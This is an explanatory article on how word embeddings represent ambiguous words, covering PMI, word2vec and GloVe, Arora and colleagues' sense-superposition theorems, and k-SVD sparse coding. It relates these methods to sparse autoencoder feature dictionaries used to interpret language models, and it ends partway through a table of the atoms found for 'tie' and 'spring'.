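# Word senses in sparse decompositions of word embeddings, and what they imply for feature dictionaries

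## What is a word embedding, and why are words with several meanings a problem for it?

A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The list is a vector, which marks a direction in a space with one dimension for each number. Words with related meanings end up close together in that space, so embeddings were commonly used in search, question answering and document classification in the 2010s.

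Many words have more than one meaning, but an ordinary embedding gives each word only one vector. Between about 2012 and 2020, researchers found that they could split these vectors into a few reusable parts, and that the parts of an ambiguous word often matched its different meanings. Researchers now use a closely related method to interpret large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In both cases, they look for a few meaningful directions in a dense vector, one whose individual entries mean little by themselves. The older results matter because researchers could check the directions against meanings that lexicographers had already listed, while nobody has such a list for the inside of a language model.

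### From word counts to vectors

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues observed in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that many language programs of the time stored words as positions in a numbered list, which didn't represent how similar the words were. In such a list, *shirt* is no closer to *jacket* than to *galaxy*. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris had proposed the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, and J. R. Firth had argued along the same lines. If they were right, a program can learn something about a word's meaning by counting the words that occur near it.

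Raw counts mislead, because *the* occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure that Church and Hanks (1990) brought into language processing in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Here w is a word, c is a word in its context (say, within five positions), and P is probability, estimated from counts. Suppose a small collection of texts yields 1,000,000 word-context pairs, and *tie* is the word in 1,000 of them. The figures below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

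| Context word | Pairs containing it | Expected with *tie* by chance | Observed with *tie* | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shirt | 2,000 | 2 | 40 | 3.0 |
| match | 4,000 | 4 | 40 | 2.3 |
| cable | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| the | 50,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

*The* and *shirt* occur near *tie* about equally often, but only *shirt* helps identify what *tie* means. Pointwise mutual information accounts for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. A pair that occurs together less often than chance predicts gets a negative value, and a pair that never occurs together gets minus infinity, so practitioners often replace every negative value with zero.

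The PMI column is already a vector for *tie*, but in full it would have one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Word embeddings compress such lists into a few hundred numbers. The best-known method, word2vec, does this without ever building the table. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that most later work uses, skip-gram with negative sampling. Each word starts with two vectors, one for when it is the word and one for when it is the context. For each word-context pair in the text, the program adjusts the two vectors to raise their dot product (multiply them entry by entry, then add up). It also draws a few context words at random and lowers their dot products with the word. Two to five random draws per real pair are enough for a large text. Mikolov's group used a billion words of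 news to train 300-number vectors for a vocabulary of 692,000 words. Users normally keep only the word vectors.

Nothing in this procedure mentions PMI. In 2014, however, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the training objective is at its best when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log n

where n is the number of random draws per real pair. Training amounts to telling real pairs from random ones, and the ideal score for that job is the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real. In the example, *tie* and *shirt* occur together 40 times, and random drawing with n = 5 would produce the same pair about 10 times. The odds are 4 to 1, and log 4 is 1.4, which is the PMI of 3.0 minus log 5.

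The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently. Three hundred dimensions are far too few, so training can only approximate the equation. Levy and Goldberg noted that it puts more weight on fitting frequent pairs than rare ones.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), the other standard method, fits vectors to the counts so that the dot product of a word and a context word, plus an adjustable offset for each, is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. The offsets can account for how common each word is, leaving the dot product much like PMI. The paper's motivating example compares *ice* with *steam*. In a collection of 6 billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was less than a tenth as likely. The ratio was close to 1 for *water*, which goes with both,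 and *fashion*, which goes with neither. Because the method works with logarithms, such a ratio becomes a difference between two word vectors.

*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) treats PMI compression, GloVe and skip-gram as one family for these reasons. All three produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence.

### Measuring closeness

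To compare two word vectors, researchers mostly use the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (Schütze, 1998) gives a hypothetical example in which *judge* occurs 300 times near *legal* and 75 times near *clothes*, while *robe* occurs 133 times near *legal* and 200 times near *clothes*. Treating these counts as two-entry vectors gives a cosine of about 0.74. That would be much more striking in 300 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero.

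### One vector for every *tie*

In the table above, *shirt*, *match* and *cable* all have a high PMI with *tie*. A tie can be a strip of cloth worn with a shirt, a drawn match or a fastener that holds cables together. The program distinguishes words only by their spelling, so every occurrence of *tie* adjusts the same vector, whatever its meaning.

Schütze described how a vector of co-occurrence counts for *suit* "conflates senses". It adds the neighbours of the lawsuit sense to those of the garment sense, so it lies somewhere between the legal direction and the clothing direction. This follows directly for raw counts, because each occurrence of *suit* has one meaning or the other and the counts add up. It is far from obvious that the same should hold for word2vec and GloVe, which involve logarithms and a complicated fitting procedure.

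*Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning* (Reisinger and Mooney, 2010) describes the problem geometrically. *Club* is similar to both *bat* and *association*, but *bat* and *association* are not similar to each other. In a vector space, two points that are both very near a third cannot be far apart. If the vectors for *bat* and *association* are at right angles, for example, no vector can have a cosine above 0.71 with both. A single vector for *club* must therefore be either moderately close to each or closer to one than the other.

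In practice, the single vector leans towards the word's more common meaning. For a sentence about a prisoner receiving a book in his cell, Reisinger and Mooney's single-vector method returned *protein* as the word closest to *cell*.

### The older remedy: one vector per sense

The natural response was to give each meaning its own vector. Nobody had labelled the meanings of billions of words by hand, so researchers used a program to sort each word's occurrences into groups.

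Schütze did this in three steps. He first added up the vectors of the words around each occurrence of the ambiguous word, giving topical words more weight than words that turn up everywhere. He then clustered the resulting context vectors. Finally, he used the average of each cluster as the vector of one sense. A new occurrence is assigned the sense whose vector is closest to its context vector. Schütze tested the method on ten real ambiguous words and ten pseudowords, artificial ambiguous words made by merging two unrelated expressions into one token throughout the text. In the best settings, it assigned an average of about 90% of occurrences to the right one of two senses, though accuracy varied a good deal between words. With two clusters, accuracy was 95% for *suit* but 56% for *space*, no better than always guessing the more common sense. Schütze's explanation was that the method relies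 on topic, and *space* in the sense of area or volume can occur in a text about almost anything.

Reisinger and Mooney used the same idea to measure similarity between words. With one vector per word, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with human ratings of a standard set of 353 word pairs. With twenty vectors per word, the correlation was 0.76. Both figures are for Wikipedia text and their better method of weighting the counts. They also asked people to choose between the near-synonyms that the two methods produced for a word in a sentence. The raters showed no clear preference when the word had its more common meaning, but they preferred the method with several vectors when it had a rarer one. In the prison sentence, that method had produced *incarcerated*.

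Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, applied the same remedy to embeddings trained by a neural network. They clustered the contexts of each word into ten groups, relabelled every occurrence with its group number, and trained a vector for each label. One vector for *bank* then had *corporation* and *insurance* among its nearest neighbours, and another had *shore* and *coast*. On a new test of how similar words are when read in sentences, the correlation with human judgement rose from 0.586 with one vector per word to 0.657 with ten.

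Experiments by Reisinger and Mooney and by Huang and colleagues support the claim that several vectors per word do better than one when a program compares words by cosine. They do not establish that a single vector loses a word's separate meanings. A cosine reduces two whole vectors to one number, so the test cannot distinguish a vector that has lost the meanings from one that still contains them in combination. By this time, however, it was commonly thought that a single vector could not represent an ambiguous word adequately. Reisinger and Mooney called it "simply incapable" of capturing multiple meanings, and Huang and colleagues wrote that one representation "simply cannot capture the different meanings".

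The remedy also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the number of clusters, and ten vectors per word is too many for most words. As the number grows, each cluster contains fewer occurrences and the vectors become noisier. Clusters also don't have to match meanings. One of the clusters that Reisinger and Mooney found for *position* came from reports about hurricanes, and they were careful not to equate clusters with dictionary senses. The method also treats each word separately, so it doesn't connect the clothing sense of *tie* with *shirt* or *jacket*.

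### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, left the single vectors as they were and looked for the meanings inside them. Their tool was sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, which already had a history in neuroscience and image processing. It writes every word vector as a sum of a few directions from one shared set:

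v_w = α_{w,1} A_1 + α_{w,2} A_2 + … + α_{w,m} A_m + η_w, with at most k of the coefficients α nonzero

Here v_w is the vector of word w, the A's are the m shared directions, the α's are the coefficients, which measure how much of each direction the word contains, and η_w is the remaining error. The set of directions is called the dictionary, though it is not a dictionary of words. The algorithm receives only the word vectors and must find both the directions and the coefficients. It tries to minimize the sum of squared errors over all words.

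Without the limit k, a dictionary with more directions than the vectors have dimensions can generally rebuild a vector exactly in infinitely many ways, none of which means much. Allowing only a handful of directions per word, from a dictionary much smaller than the vocabulary, forces different words to share directions. The hope is that *tie* shares one direction with *shirt* and *jacket* and another with words for sports results. Arora's group called such directions discourse atoms. With k = 1, every word belongs to exactly one group, and the method reduces to ordinary clustering. A larger k lets the groups overlap, so an ambiguous word can belong to several.

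The method now in use on language models has the same shape. A language model has no single fixed vector for *tie* as it reads. At each of its layers it computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its particular context. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild these activations:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, and the d_i are the learned directions, which together form a feature dictionary. The number f_i(x) is zero or positive and gives the strength of feature i in x. There are usually many more features than dimensions. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 32 times as many features as dimensions by default.

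The sparse coding above searches for the best few directions separately for each vector, whereas an SAE computes its coefficients with an encoder, one fixed formula for all inputs. In the basic design, the encoder takes weighted sums of the entries of x, adds a constant to each and sets negative results to zero, with no strict limit on the number of active features. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the f_i(x), so every active feature adds to the penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ leaves few features active but loses information, while a low λ allows the activation to be rebuilt well but makes the features harder for people to interpret.

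### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

The terms *polysemous* and *polysemantic* are easy to confuse. A polysemous word has more than one meaning. Linguists often keep the term for words with related meanings, such as the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, and call words with unrelated meanings homonyms, but researchers who study word vectors commonly use "polysemous" for both. *Polysemantic* describes a part of a network, typically a single neuron (one entry of an activation), that responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that activated on both recipes and legal citations would be polysemantic, even if every word in those texts had only one meaning.

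Minegishi and colleagues draw the same distinction, but suggest that a neuron may look polysemantic simply because it responds to a polysemous word. For example, *space* is one token whether it means outer space or a gap between two teeth, and a neuron may respond to it in both cases. They therefore use ambiguous words to test SAEs, checking whether the strongest feature changes when the meaning does. An SAE could pass that test and still mix up the recipes and the legal citations, because that confusion doesn't involve an ambiguous word.

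## Why would an ambiguous word's vector be a weighted sum of its senses?

The raw counts for *tie* are the sum of the counts for its senses, but word2vec and GloVe fit their vectors to logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Arora and colleagues nevertheless argued that the vectors add up too, at least approximately:

v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + …

Here v_tie1 is the vector that the clothing sense would have had if each sense of *tie* had its own spelling throughout the text, and the α's are positive weights. This claim is known as sense superposition. *sense2vec* (2015) had already described the vector of an ambiguous word as a "superposition" of its meanings, but it treated this as a defect to remove and did not derive it.

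The argument has two versions, both of which start from a simplified model of how text is generated. In the 2016 version, the weights depend on the logarithm of the ratio of the two senses' frequencies. Arora and colleagues' 2018 journal version has a shorter proof, in which each weight is the sense's share of the word's occurrences.

### A topic that drifts through the text

The picture comes from an earlier paper by the same group. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, wanted to explain why the dot products of word vectors approximate PMI with only a few hundred dimensions, which Levy and Goldberg's equation does not explain. They modelled a text as the output of a random process. At each position there is a vector c, the discourse vector, which represents what the text is about at that point. The process picks a word at random, favouring words whose vectors point the same way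 as c:

P(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

The partition function Z_c is the sum of exp(c · v_w) over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a word whose dot product with c is 4 is about 55 times as likely as one whose dot product is 0. After each word, c takes a small random step, so nearby words come from nearly the same topic. In the long run, c points in every direction equally often. The model has no grammar, and word order within a topic makes no difference.

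If Z_c is about the same number Z for every topic, the probabilities have simple formulas. With d dimensions,

log P(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

log P(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

The second formula is for two adjacent words. Both formulas come from averaging exp(c · v) over all topics. When c points in a random direction, c · v is nearly normally distributed, and the average of its exponential depends only on the length of v. Subtracting the two single-word formulas from the pair formula gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ (v_w · v_w′) / d.

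### Theorem 1: from the average context to the word

The 2018 proof keeps the rule for choosing words but changes two details. All n words in a window now share one topic vector, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how widely topics spread in each direction. The partition function may now grow with the length of c, but it still must not depend on its direction:

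Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²)

The proof estimates the topic of a window in two ways and sets the two estimates equal. Suppose first that we know only that the window contains the word w. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a topic given the word is proportional to the probability of the word given the topic times the prior probability of the topic:

P(c | w) ∝ exp(v_w · c − ‖c‖²) · exp(−½ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)

The exponent contains one term that is linear in c and others that are quadratic, so this is again a Gaussian distribution. Completing the square gives its mean:

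E[c | w] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

where I is the identity matrix. The best guess at the topic is therefore the word's own vector, multiplied by a fixed matrix.

Now suppose that we know all n words in the window. Since the process draws them independently once it has the topic, their probabilities multiply and their vectors add up in the exponent. The partition function enters n times instead of once:

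E[c | w₁, …, w_n] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v_w₁ + … + v_w_n)

Averaging this second estimate over all windows that contain w must give the first one, because the average of the better-informed guesses equals the less-informed guess (the law of total expectation). Setting them equal and solving for v_w gives Theorem 1:

v_w ≈ A u_w, with A = n (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

Here u_w is the average context of w, which is the mean of the word vectors in each window containing w, averaged over all such windows. The matrix A stretches each direction by a factor of n(1 + 2σ²)/(1 + 2nσ²), where n is the number of words in a window and σ² is the variance of the topics in that direction. With ten words in a window, the factor is about 1.4 for a variance of 1 and 8.5 for a variance of 0.01, so A gives less weight to the directions that common words share. In the original model, where topics lie on a sphere, A would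 be the identity matrix and the average context would already be the word vector.

A depends only on Σ and n, so it is the same matrix for every word, and it would be the same for *tie1* and *tie2* if they had their own spellings.

### Theorem 2: splitting the average by sense

Take the 1,000 windows around *tie*, 900 with the clothing sense and 100 with the match sense. Let u₁ be the average context of the 900 and u₂ that of the 100. The average over all 1,000 is

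u_tie = (900 u₁ + 100 u₂) / 1,000 = 0.9 u₁ + 0.1 u₂

Multiplying by A preserves sums, so

v_tie ≈ A u_tie = 0.9 A u₁ + 0.1 A u₂ ≈ 0.9 v_tie1 + 0.1 v_tie2

This proves Theorem 2. In general, if the senses of a word occur f₁, f₂, … times, the weight of sense i is f_i divided by the word's total occurrences. The text must be long enough for the averages to converge, and rare senses need the most text.

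An ambiguous word's vector can be much closer to one sense than to another. If the two sense vectors have the same length and are at right angles, v_tie has a cosine of 0.99 with the clothing sense and 0.11 with the match sense. If each sense occurred 500 times, both cosines would be 0.71.

The logarithms that made the result surprising still pose a problem. If both senses follow the exponential rule exactly, the probability of the merged word is a sum of two exponentials, exp(c · v_tie1) + exp(c · v_tie2), divided by Z_c. No single vector reproduces that sum for every topic. Theorem 2 therefore describes the vector obtained by applying A to the average context of *tie*. Experiments are needed to test whether word2vec or GloVe learns that same vector for such a word.

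### What the proof assumes

Applying Bayes' rule means dividing by Z_c. If Z_c varied with the direction of c, the division would favour topics with a small Z_c. The distribution of c would no longer be Gaussian, and its mean would no longer be a fixed matrix times v_w. Arora and colleagues proved in the *RAND-WALK* paper that Z_c is nearly constant if the word vectors are scattered evenly in all directions. They also tested 1,000 random directions using vectors trained on Wikipedia and found that Z_c was mostly within 10% of its average.

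Random directions are a lenient test, however. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) showed that real word vectors are unevenly scattered. They share a common component, between a sixth and a half as long as an average word vector, and much of what remains lies in a handful of directions. A random direction in 300 dimensions is almost at right angles to those few, so it rarely reveals the unevenness. When Mu and Viswanath computed Z_c along the main axes of the word vectors instead, the smallest value was 0.7 times the largest for word2vec and only 0.065 times the largest for GloVe. Part of that difference arose because they used a c of length 1 for both, although the GloVe vectors were about four times as long. Removing the common component and the two or three strongest directions raised the ratios to 0.95 and 0.6, respectively. The assumption is thus roughly right for most directions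 but badly wrong for the few that most words share.

Passing the test would not confirm the rest of the model either. Khalife, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *Further results on latent discourse models and word embeddings*, proved that Z_c also stays nearly constant for vectors drawn uniformly from a cube, which are not Gaussian. They then checked the model's predictions on Wikipedia. The squared length of a word's vector rose with the logarithm of its frequency, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 for vectors trained by the method from the *RAND-WALK* paper. The predicted link between PMI and dot products was much weaker, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.24 across several text collections and numbers of dimensions. This weakens the 2016 proof of sense superposition, which assumed that dot products equal PMI exactly, more than the 2018 proof, which does not use PMI.

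The proof also needs the words in a window to be independent once the topic is known, since otherwise their vectors would not simply add up. Real phrases violate this. Frandsen and Ge (2019), in *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition*, gave the example of *complex number*, whose meaning is not the meaning of *complex* plus the meaning of *number*. In their extension of the model, a topic can produce a grammatically linked pair of words a and b, and the best estimate of the topic then points along

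v_a + v_b + T(v_a, v_b, ·)

where T is a three-way array of numbers, learned from the text, that turns two vectors into a correction. If a and b are both neighbours of *tie*, the correction does little harm to Theorem 2, because it is one more quantity to average over windows, and the average still splits by sense. If *tie* itself is one of the pair, the correction contains the vector of *tie*. It would be different for *tie1* and *tie2*, and the clean split is lost. Senses that occur mainly in fixed phrases should therefore fit the theorem worst.

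Theorem 2 compares the vector of *tie* with vectors from a hypothetical text in which its senses have different spellings, and it assumes that all other words have the same vectors in both. This assumption is harmless when only one word among tens of thousands is respelled. If every ambiguous word were respelled at once, the contexts themselves would change, and u₁ and u₂ would no longer be built from the same vectors as u_tie. A new training run could also rotate the entire set of vectors, since a rotation preserves every dot product, so adding vectors from separate runs would be meaningless.

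### Does the linear map exist in practice?

Theorem 1 can be tested without assuming that topics drift. Arora and colleagues computed the average contexts of words, fitted the matrix A by linear regression on some words, and used it to predict the vectors of words left out of the fit. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the trained vectors, compared with about 0.58 for the average contexts without A. The original model, in which A is the identity, is therefore too simple, but a single matrix for the whole vocabulary works very well.

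In *A La Carte Embedding*, Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) used the same map to make vectors for words that are too rare to train on. In one test, they took 300 words with known vectors, left them out when fitting A, and tried to reconstruct each vector from only the word's definition. They then ranked the vocabulary of about 259,000 words by closeness to the reconstruction. The word's true vector had a median rank of 165.5. Simply adding up the vectors of the words in the definition gave a median rank of 3,381, or 861 after removing very common words such as *the*.

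These results make sense superposition much less vulnerable to criticisms of the random-walk model. The step from Theorem 1 to Theorem 2 uses only arithmetic. If the same matrix turns average contexts into vectors for both ambiguous words and their separate senses, then an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, even if text isn't generated by a random walk.

The result is less certain for rare senses, because the map's error can be larger than their contribution to the vector. At a cosine of 0.95, the prediction misses a part of the vector about 0.3 times as long as the vector itself, while the match sense in the example above contributed only about 0.11. That sense could still be detectable if the error were spread randomly over 300 dimensions, because very little of it would then fall in any one direction. The theorem does not guarantee that the error is spread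 this way.

### Merging words on purpose

Testing Theorem 2 directly requires a vector for each sense, which ordinary text does not provide. Pseudowords, which Schütze had used to test his clusters, solve this problem. The vectors of the two words merged into a pseudoword serve as its sense vectors, and the words' counts give the weights.

In 2016, Arora and colleagues merged one random pair of words at a time and computed a vector for the new token while keeping every other vector fixed. The new vector lay almost in the plane of the two old ones, with an average cosine of 0.97. This test met the conditions of the thought experiment by construction and allowed any weights on the two old vectors. The 2018 test was stricter because it compared each pseudoword's trained vector with the weighted sum that Theorem 2 predicts, and it merged many pairs in the same text. For GloVe, the average cosine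 was 0.91 with 10 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

The lower cosine, 0.77, is still far above chance, and a drop would be expected if the theorem depends on the other vectors staying fixed. Merging 30,000 pairs uses up 60,000 words, and the group's earlier Wikipedia vocabulary had only about 68,000. Many neighbours of a pseudoword are then pseudowords themselves, so the map from contexts to words no longer applies as it did before. Ordinary text lies between the two extremes, since many common words have several meanings, but few have meanings as unrelated as two random words.

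The 2018 test is better evidence that the vector is a weighted sum than that the theorem predicts the right weights. Suppose the theorem predicts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for two senses whose vectors are at right angles, but training gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The cosine between the predicted and actual vectors would still be 0.96. Even if training gave them equal weights, it would be 0.78.

A later experiment with real meanings suggests that the predicted weights are too lopsided. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used Wikipedia's links to label nouns with 34 broad classes. *Apple*, for example, is a food in some sentences and an organization in others. For a word like *apple*, they trained one ordinary vector and one vector for each of its classes. They then combined the class vectors into a plain sum and a sum weighted by each class's share of occurrences,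 as in Theorem 2. They used a small neural network to predict all of a word's classes from a single vector. With 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, the network's F1 score (a combined measure of how many classes it found and how many of its answers were right) was 0.83 for the plain sums, 0.79 for the ordinary vectors and 0.75 for the weighted sums.

If ordinary vectors were the sums in Theorem 2, they would have scored the same as the weighted sums. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded that training weights the senses somewhere between equally and in proportion to their frequency. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred this from a classifier's performance and did not measure the weights. But it is consistent with the logarithmic rule of 2016, which also gives rare senses more weight than their frequency alone would.

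### What closeness to a span can establish

Arora and colleagues also tested real ambiguous words in 2018, using sense vectors based on WordNet, a database of English word senses compiled by lexicographers. They measured the cosine between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors. The span contains every weighted sum of the sense vectors, so the test doesn't assume particular weights. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method.

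In three dimensions this would mean little, because two or three vectors already span a plane or the whole space. In 300 dimensions, a handful of vectors span a tiny part of the space. The average squared cosine between a random vector and the span of k other random vectors is k/300, so for five senses the cosine would typically be about 0.13. Reaching 0.73 would take around 160 random vectors.

Unlike random vectors, real word vectors all share a component that makes any two of them somewhat similar. The lengths that Mu and Viswanath reported allow a rough correction for this. If word vectors consisted of that shared component plus a random remainder, a word would have a cosine of about 0.3 with the span of five unrelated words for GloVe, and about 0.45 for skip-gram. The dominant directions would raise these figures further. The WordNet result is still well above these estimates, but by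 less than the comparison with random vectors suggests. At its cosine of 0.72 to 0.76, between 42% and 48% of the word vector's squared length lies outside the span. Some of that may be due to imperfect sense vectors or to uses that WordNet does not list.

A high cosine, moreover, supports the span as a whole and not the particular vectors that the researchers used to define it. Write v₁ and v₂ for the two senses of *tie* in the worked example. Then

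0.9 v₁ + 0.1 v₂ = 0.5 (v₁ + v₂) + 0.4 (v₁ − v₂)

The vectors v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ span the same plane as the two senses and rebuild *tie* just as exactly, again with positive weights, but neither is a meaning of *tie*. Infinitely many such pairs exist, and the test would give them all the same score. In the WordNet experiment the researchers supplied the senses, so they never had to choose. The vector of *tie* alone is not enough to tell the right pair from the wrong ones, however accurate Theorem 2 is. The extra information needed has to come from other words, such as *jacket* and *scoreless*, whose vectors should contain some of the same parts.

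## How does sparse coding find the senses inside a word vector?

The vector for *tie* can be written as many different sums, and the vector alone is not enough to determine which sum separates the word's senses. Sparse coding therefore splits the vectors for every word in the vocabulary at once, using a shared set of parts.

### Why sharing narrows the choice

Suppose that word vectors had only two entries, and that five words had the vectors in this table:

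| Word | Vector | C and S | C + S and C − S | C and *tie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | (1.6, 1.2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| skirt | (1.2, 0.9) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| league | (−1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| scoreline | (−0.9, 1.2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| tie | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The clothing words lie along the direction C = (0.8, 0.6) and the sports words along S = (−0.6, 0.8), while *tie* is 2C + S. Each of the last three columns represents a possible dictionary of two directions and lists how many of them each word needs. All three dictionaries are equally accurate, since each rebuilds the five vectors exactly. The dictionary of C and S uses the fewest directions in total, because four of the five words lie along one or the other.

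This only works if the vocabulary has enough other words. With just *jacket*, *league* and *tie*, the dictionary of C and *tie* itself would need four parts in total, the same as C and S. The sports direction becomes the better choice once several words share it, which suggests that a meaning with few related words may get no direction of its own.

In practice, sparse coding limits each word to k atoms, rather than counting atoms across the whole vocabulary, and looks for the dictionary that reproduces the word vectors most accurately. A limit of two would rule out nothing in two dimensions, but in 300 dimensions any five atoms cover very little of the space. A word's vector is therefore close to a sum of five atoms only if the dictionary contains atoms that suit it.

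Arora and colleagues used their random-walk model to explain why a direction that *tie* shares with *jacket* should correspond to one of the meanings of *tie*. In this model, a word is likely when its vector has a high dot product with the current topic vector. When a text is about clothing, the topic vector should have a high dot product with *jacket*, *skirt* and the clothing sense of *tie*, so that one direction can represent the clothing sense of every word that has one. In their Wikipedia vectors, a typical direction strongly favoured only about 100 words, so the topics were narrow. Two directions looked like the same topic to a reader if their dot product was at least 0.85, and like quite different topics if it was 0.5 or less.

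An atom is therefore a topic in which a sense occurs, not the exact vector of that sense. If two meanings of a word occur in the same kind of text, they will probably share an atom.

### The k-SVD algorithm

The program has to choose the atoms and coefficients together to minimize the total squared error. Every atom has length 1, so an atom's coefficient alone measures how much of that atom a word contains. Even if the atoms were known, finding the best five out of 2,000 by brute force would mean trying about 265 trillion combinations for each word. Arora's group therefore used k-SVD, an approximate method that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced in *K-SVD* (2006) for signals such as images. It starts with randomly chosen word vectors as atoms, then alternates between two steps.

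In the first step, the atoms stay fixed and the program chooses up to k of them for each word, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the atom whose dot product with the word's vector is largest in absolute value, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After each pick, it recalculates the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. In the toy example, *tie* has a dot product of 2 with C and 1 with S, so the program chooses C, subtracts 2C and is left with S.

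This procedure is greedy: it never removes an atom once it has selected it. Suppose the dictionary also contained a direction halfway between C and S. Its dot product with *tie* would be 2.1, so the program would select it first and then add C or S to cover the remainder. The two atoms would reconstruct *tie* perfectly, but one of them would be a blend of clothing and sport.

In the second step, the program improves the atoms one at a time. To update the clothing atom, it takes the vectors of the words that use that atom and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms. For *tie*, this removes the sports part. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation, then finds the direction that best fits all the remainders, along with a new coefficient for each word. The program leaves out words that don't use the atom, because including them would give almost every word a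 small clothing coefficient and break the limit of k.

The program repeats the two steps until the error stops falling or it reaches a set number of rounds. It needs both steps because updating the atoms alone would never let a word switch to a different atom. Aharon and colleagues pointed out that the error is certain to keep falling only if the first step finds good enough combinations. Even then, the program may stop at a dictionary that no small change improves although a better one exists, so different starting atoms can lead to different results. In a test on artificial data, Aharon's group made 1,500 vectors by combining three of 50 known atoms for each, and k-SVD recovered more of the atoms than an earlier probabilistic algorithm did. Word vectors, unlike this test data, may not have a true dictionary to recover.

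k-SVD is named after k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, which is the special case where each word uses one atom with a coefficient of 1. In that case, the second step only averages the vectors in each group. When groups overlap, the subtraction in the second step lets ambiguous words contribute to an atom without distorting it much. In k-means, the whole vector of *tie* would pull the centre of a clothing cluster towards sport.

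### Five atoms per word

In 2016, Arora and colleagues applied k-SVD to 300-dimensional vectors for about 60,000 words from Wikipedia (68,430 by the count in their appendix). They used 2,000 atoms and allowed each word at most five (k = 5). If every word uses all five, the average atom appears in 150 to 170 words.

Arora and colleagues chose k = 5, or five atoms per word, by experiment. They also tried giving common words more atoms, because common words tend to have more senses, but this was no better. There is also a geometric reason to keep k small. If a word's atoms are roughly at right angles to one another, the squares of its coefficients add up to no more than about the squared length of its vector. For a vector of length 1, five equal coefficients could each be about 0.45, but twenty could each be only about 0.22. A coefficient that small means little, because among 2,000 random directions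 there is typically one with a cosine of about 0.2 to a vector of pure noise. In one test, Arora and colleagues discarded atoms with small coefficients, using a cut-off that rose from 0.1 for the most common words to 0.3 for the rarest.

Each word can use up to five atoms, whether it has one meaning or ten, so the limit is not an estimate of how many senses a word has.

### The atoms of *tie* and *spring*

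The algorithm produces numbered directions without names. To interpret an atom, researchers list the words whose vectors have the highest cosine with it. These are the atoms that the 2016 paper gives for *tie* and *spring*, with topic labels added here:

| Word | Six words nearest to the atom | Apparent topic |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | clothing |
| tie | season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | league sport |
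| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | match results |
| tie | wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | wiring |
| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | opera singers |
| spring | beginning, until, months, earlier, year, last | dates |
| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers, wheels, damper | vehicle suspension |
| spring | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant, lilies, flowered | flowers |
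| spring | creek, brook, river, fork, piney, elk | streams |
| spring | humid, winters, summers, ppen, warm, temperatures | climate |

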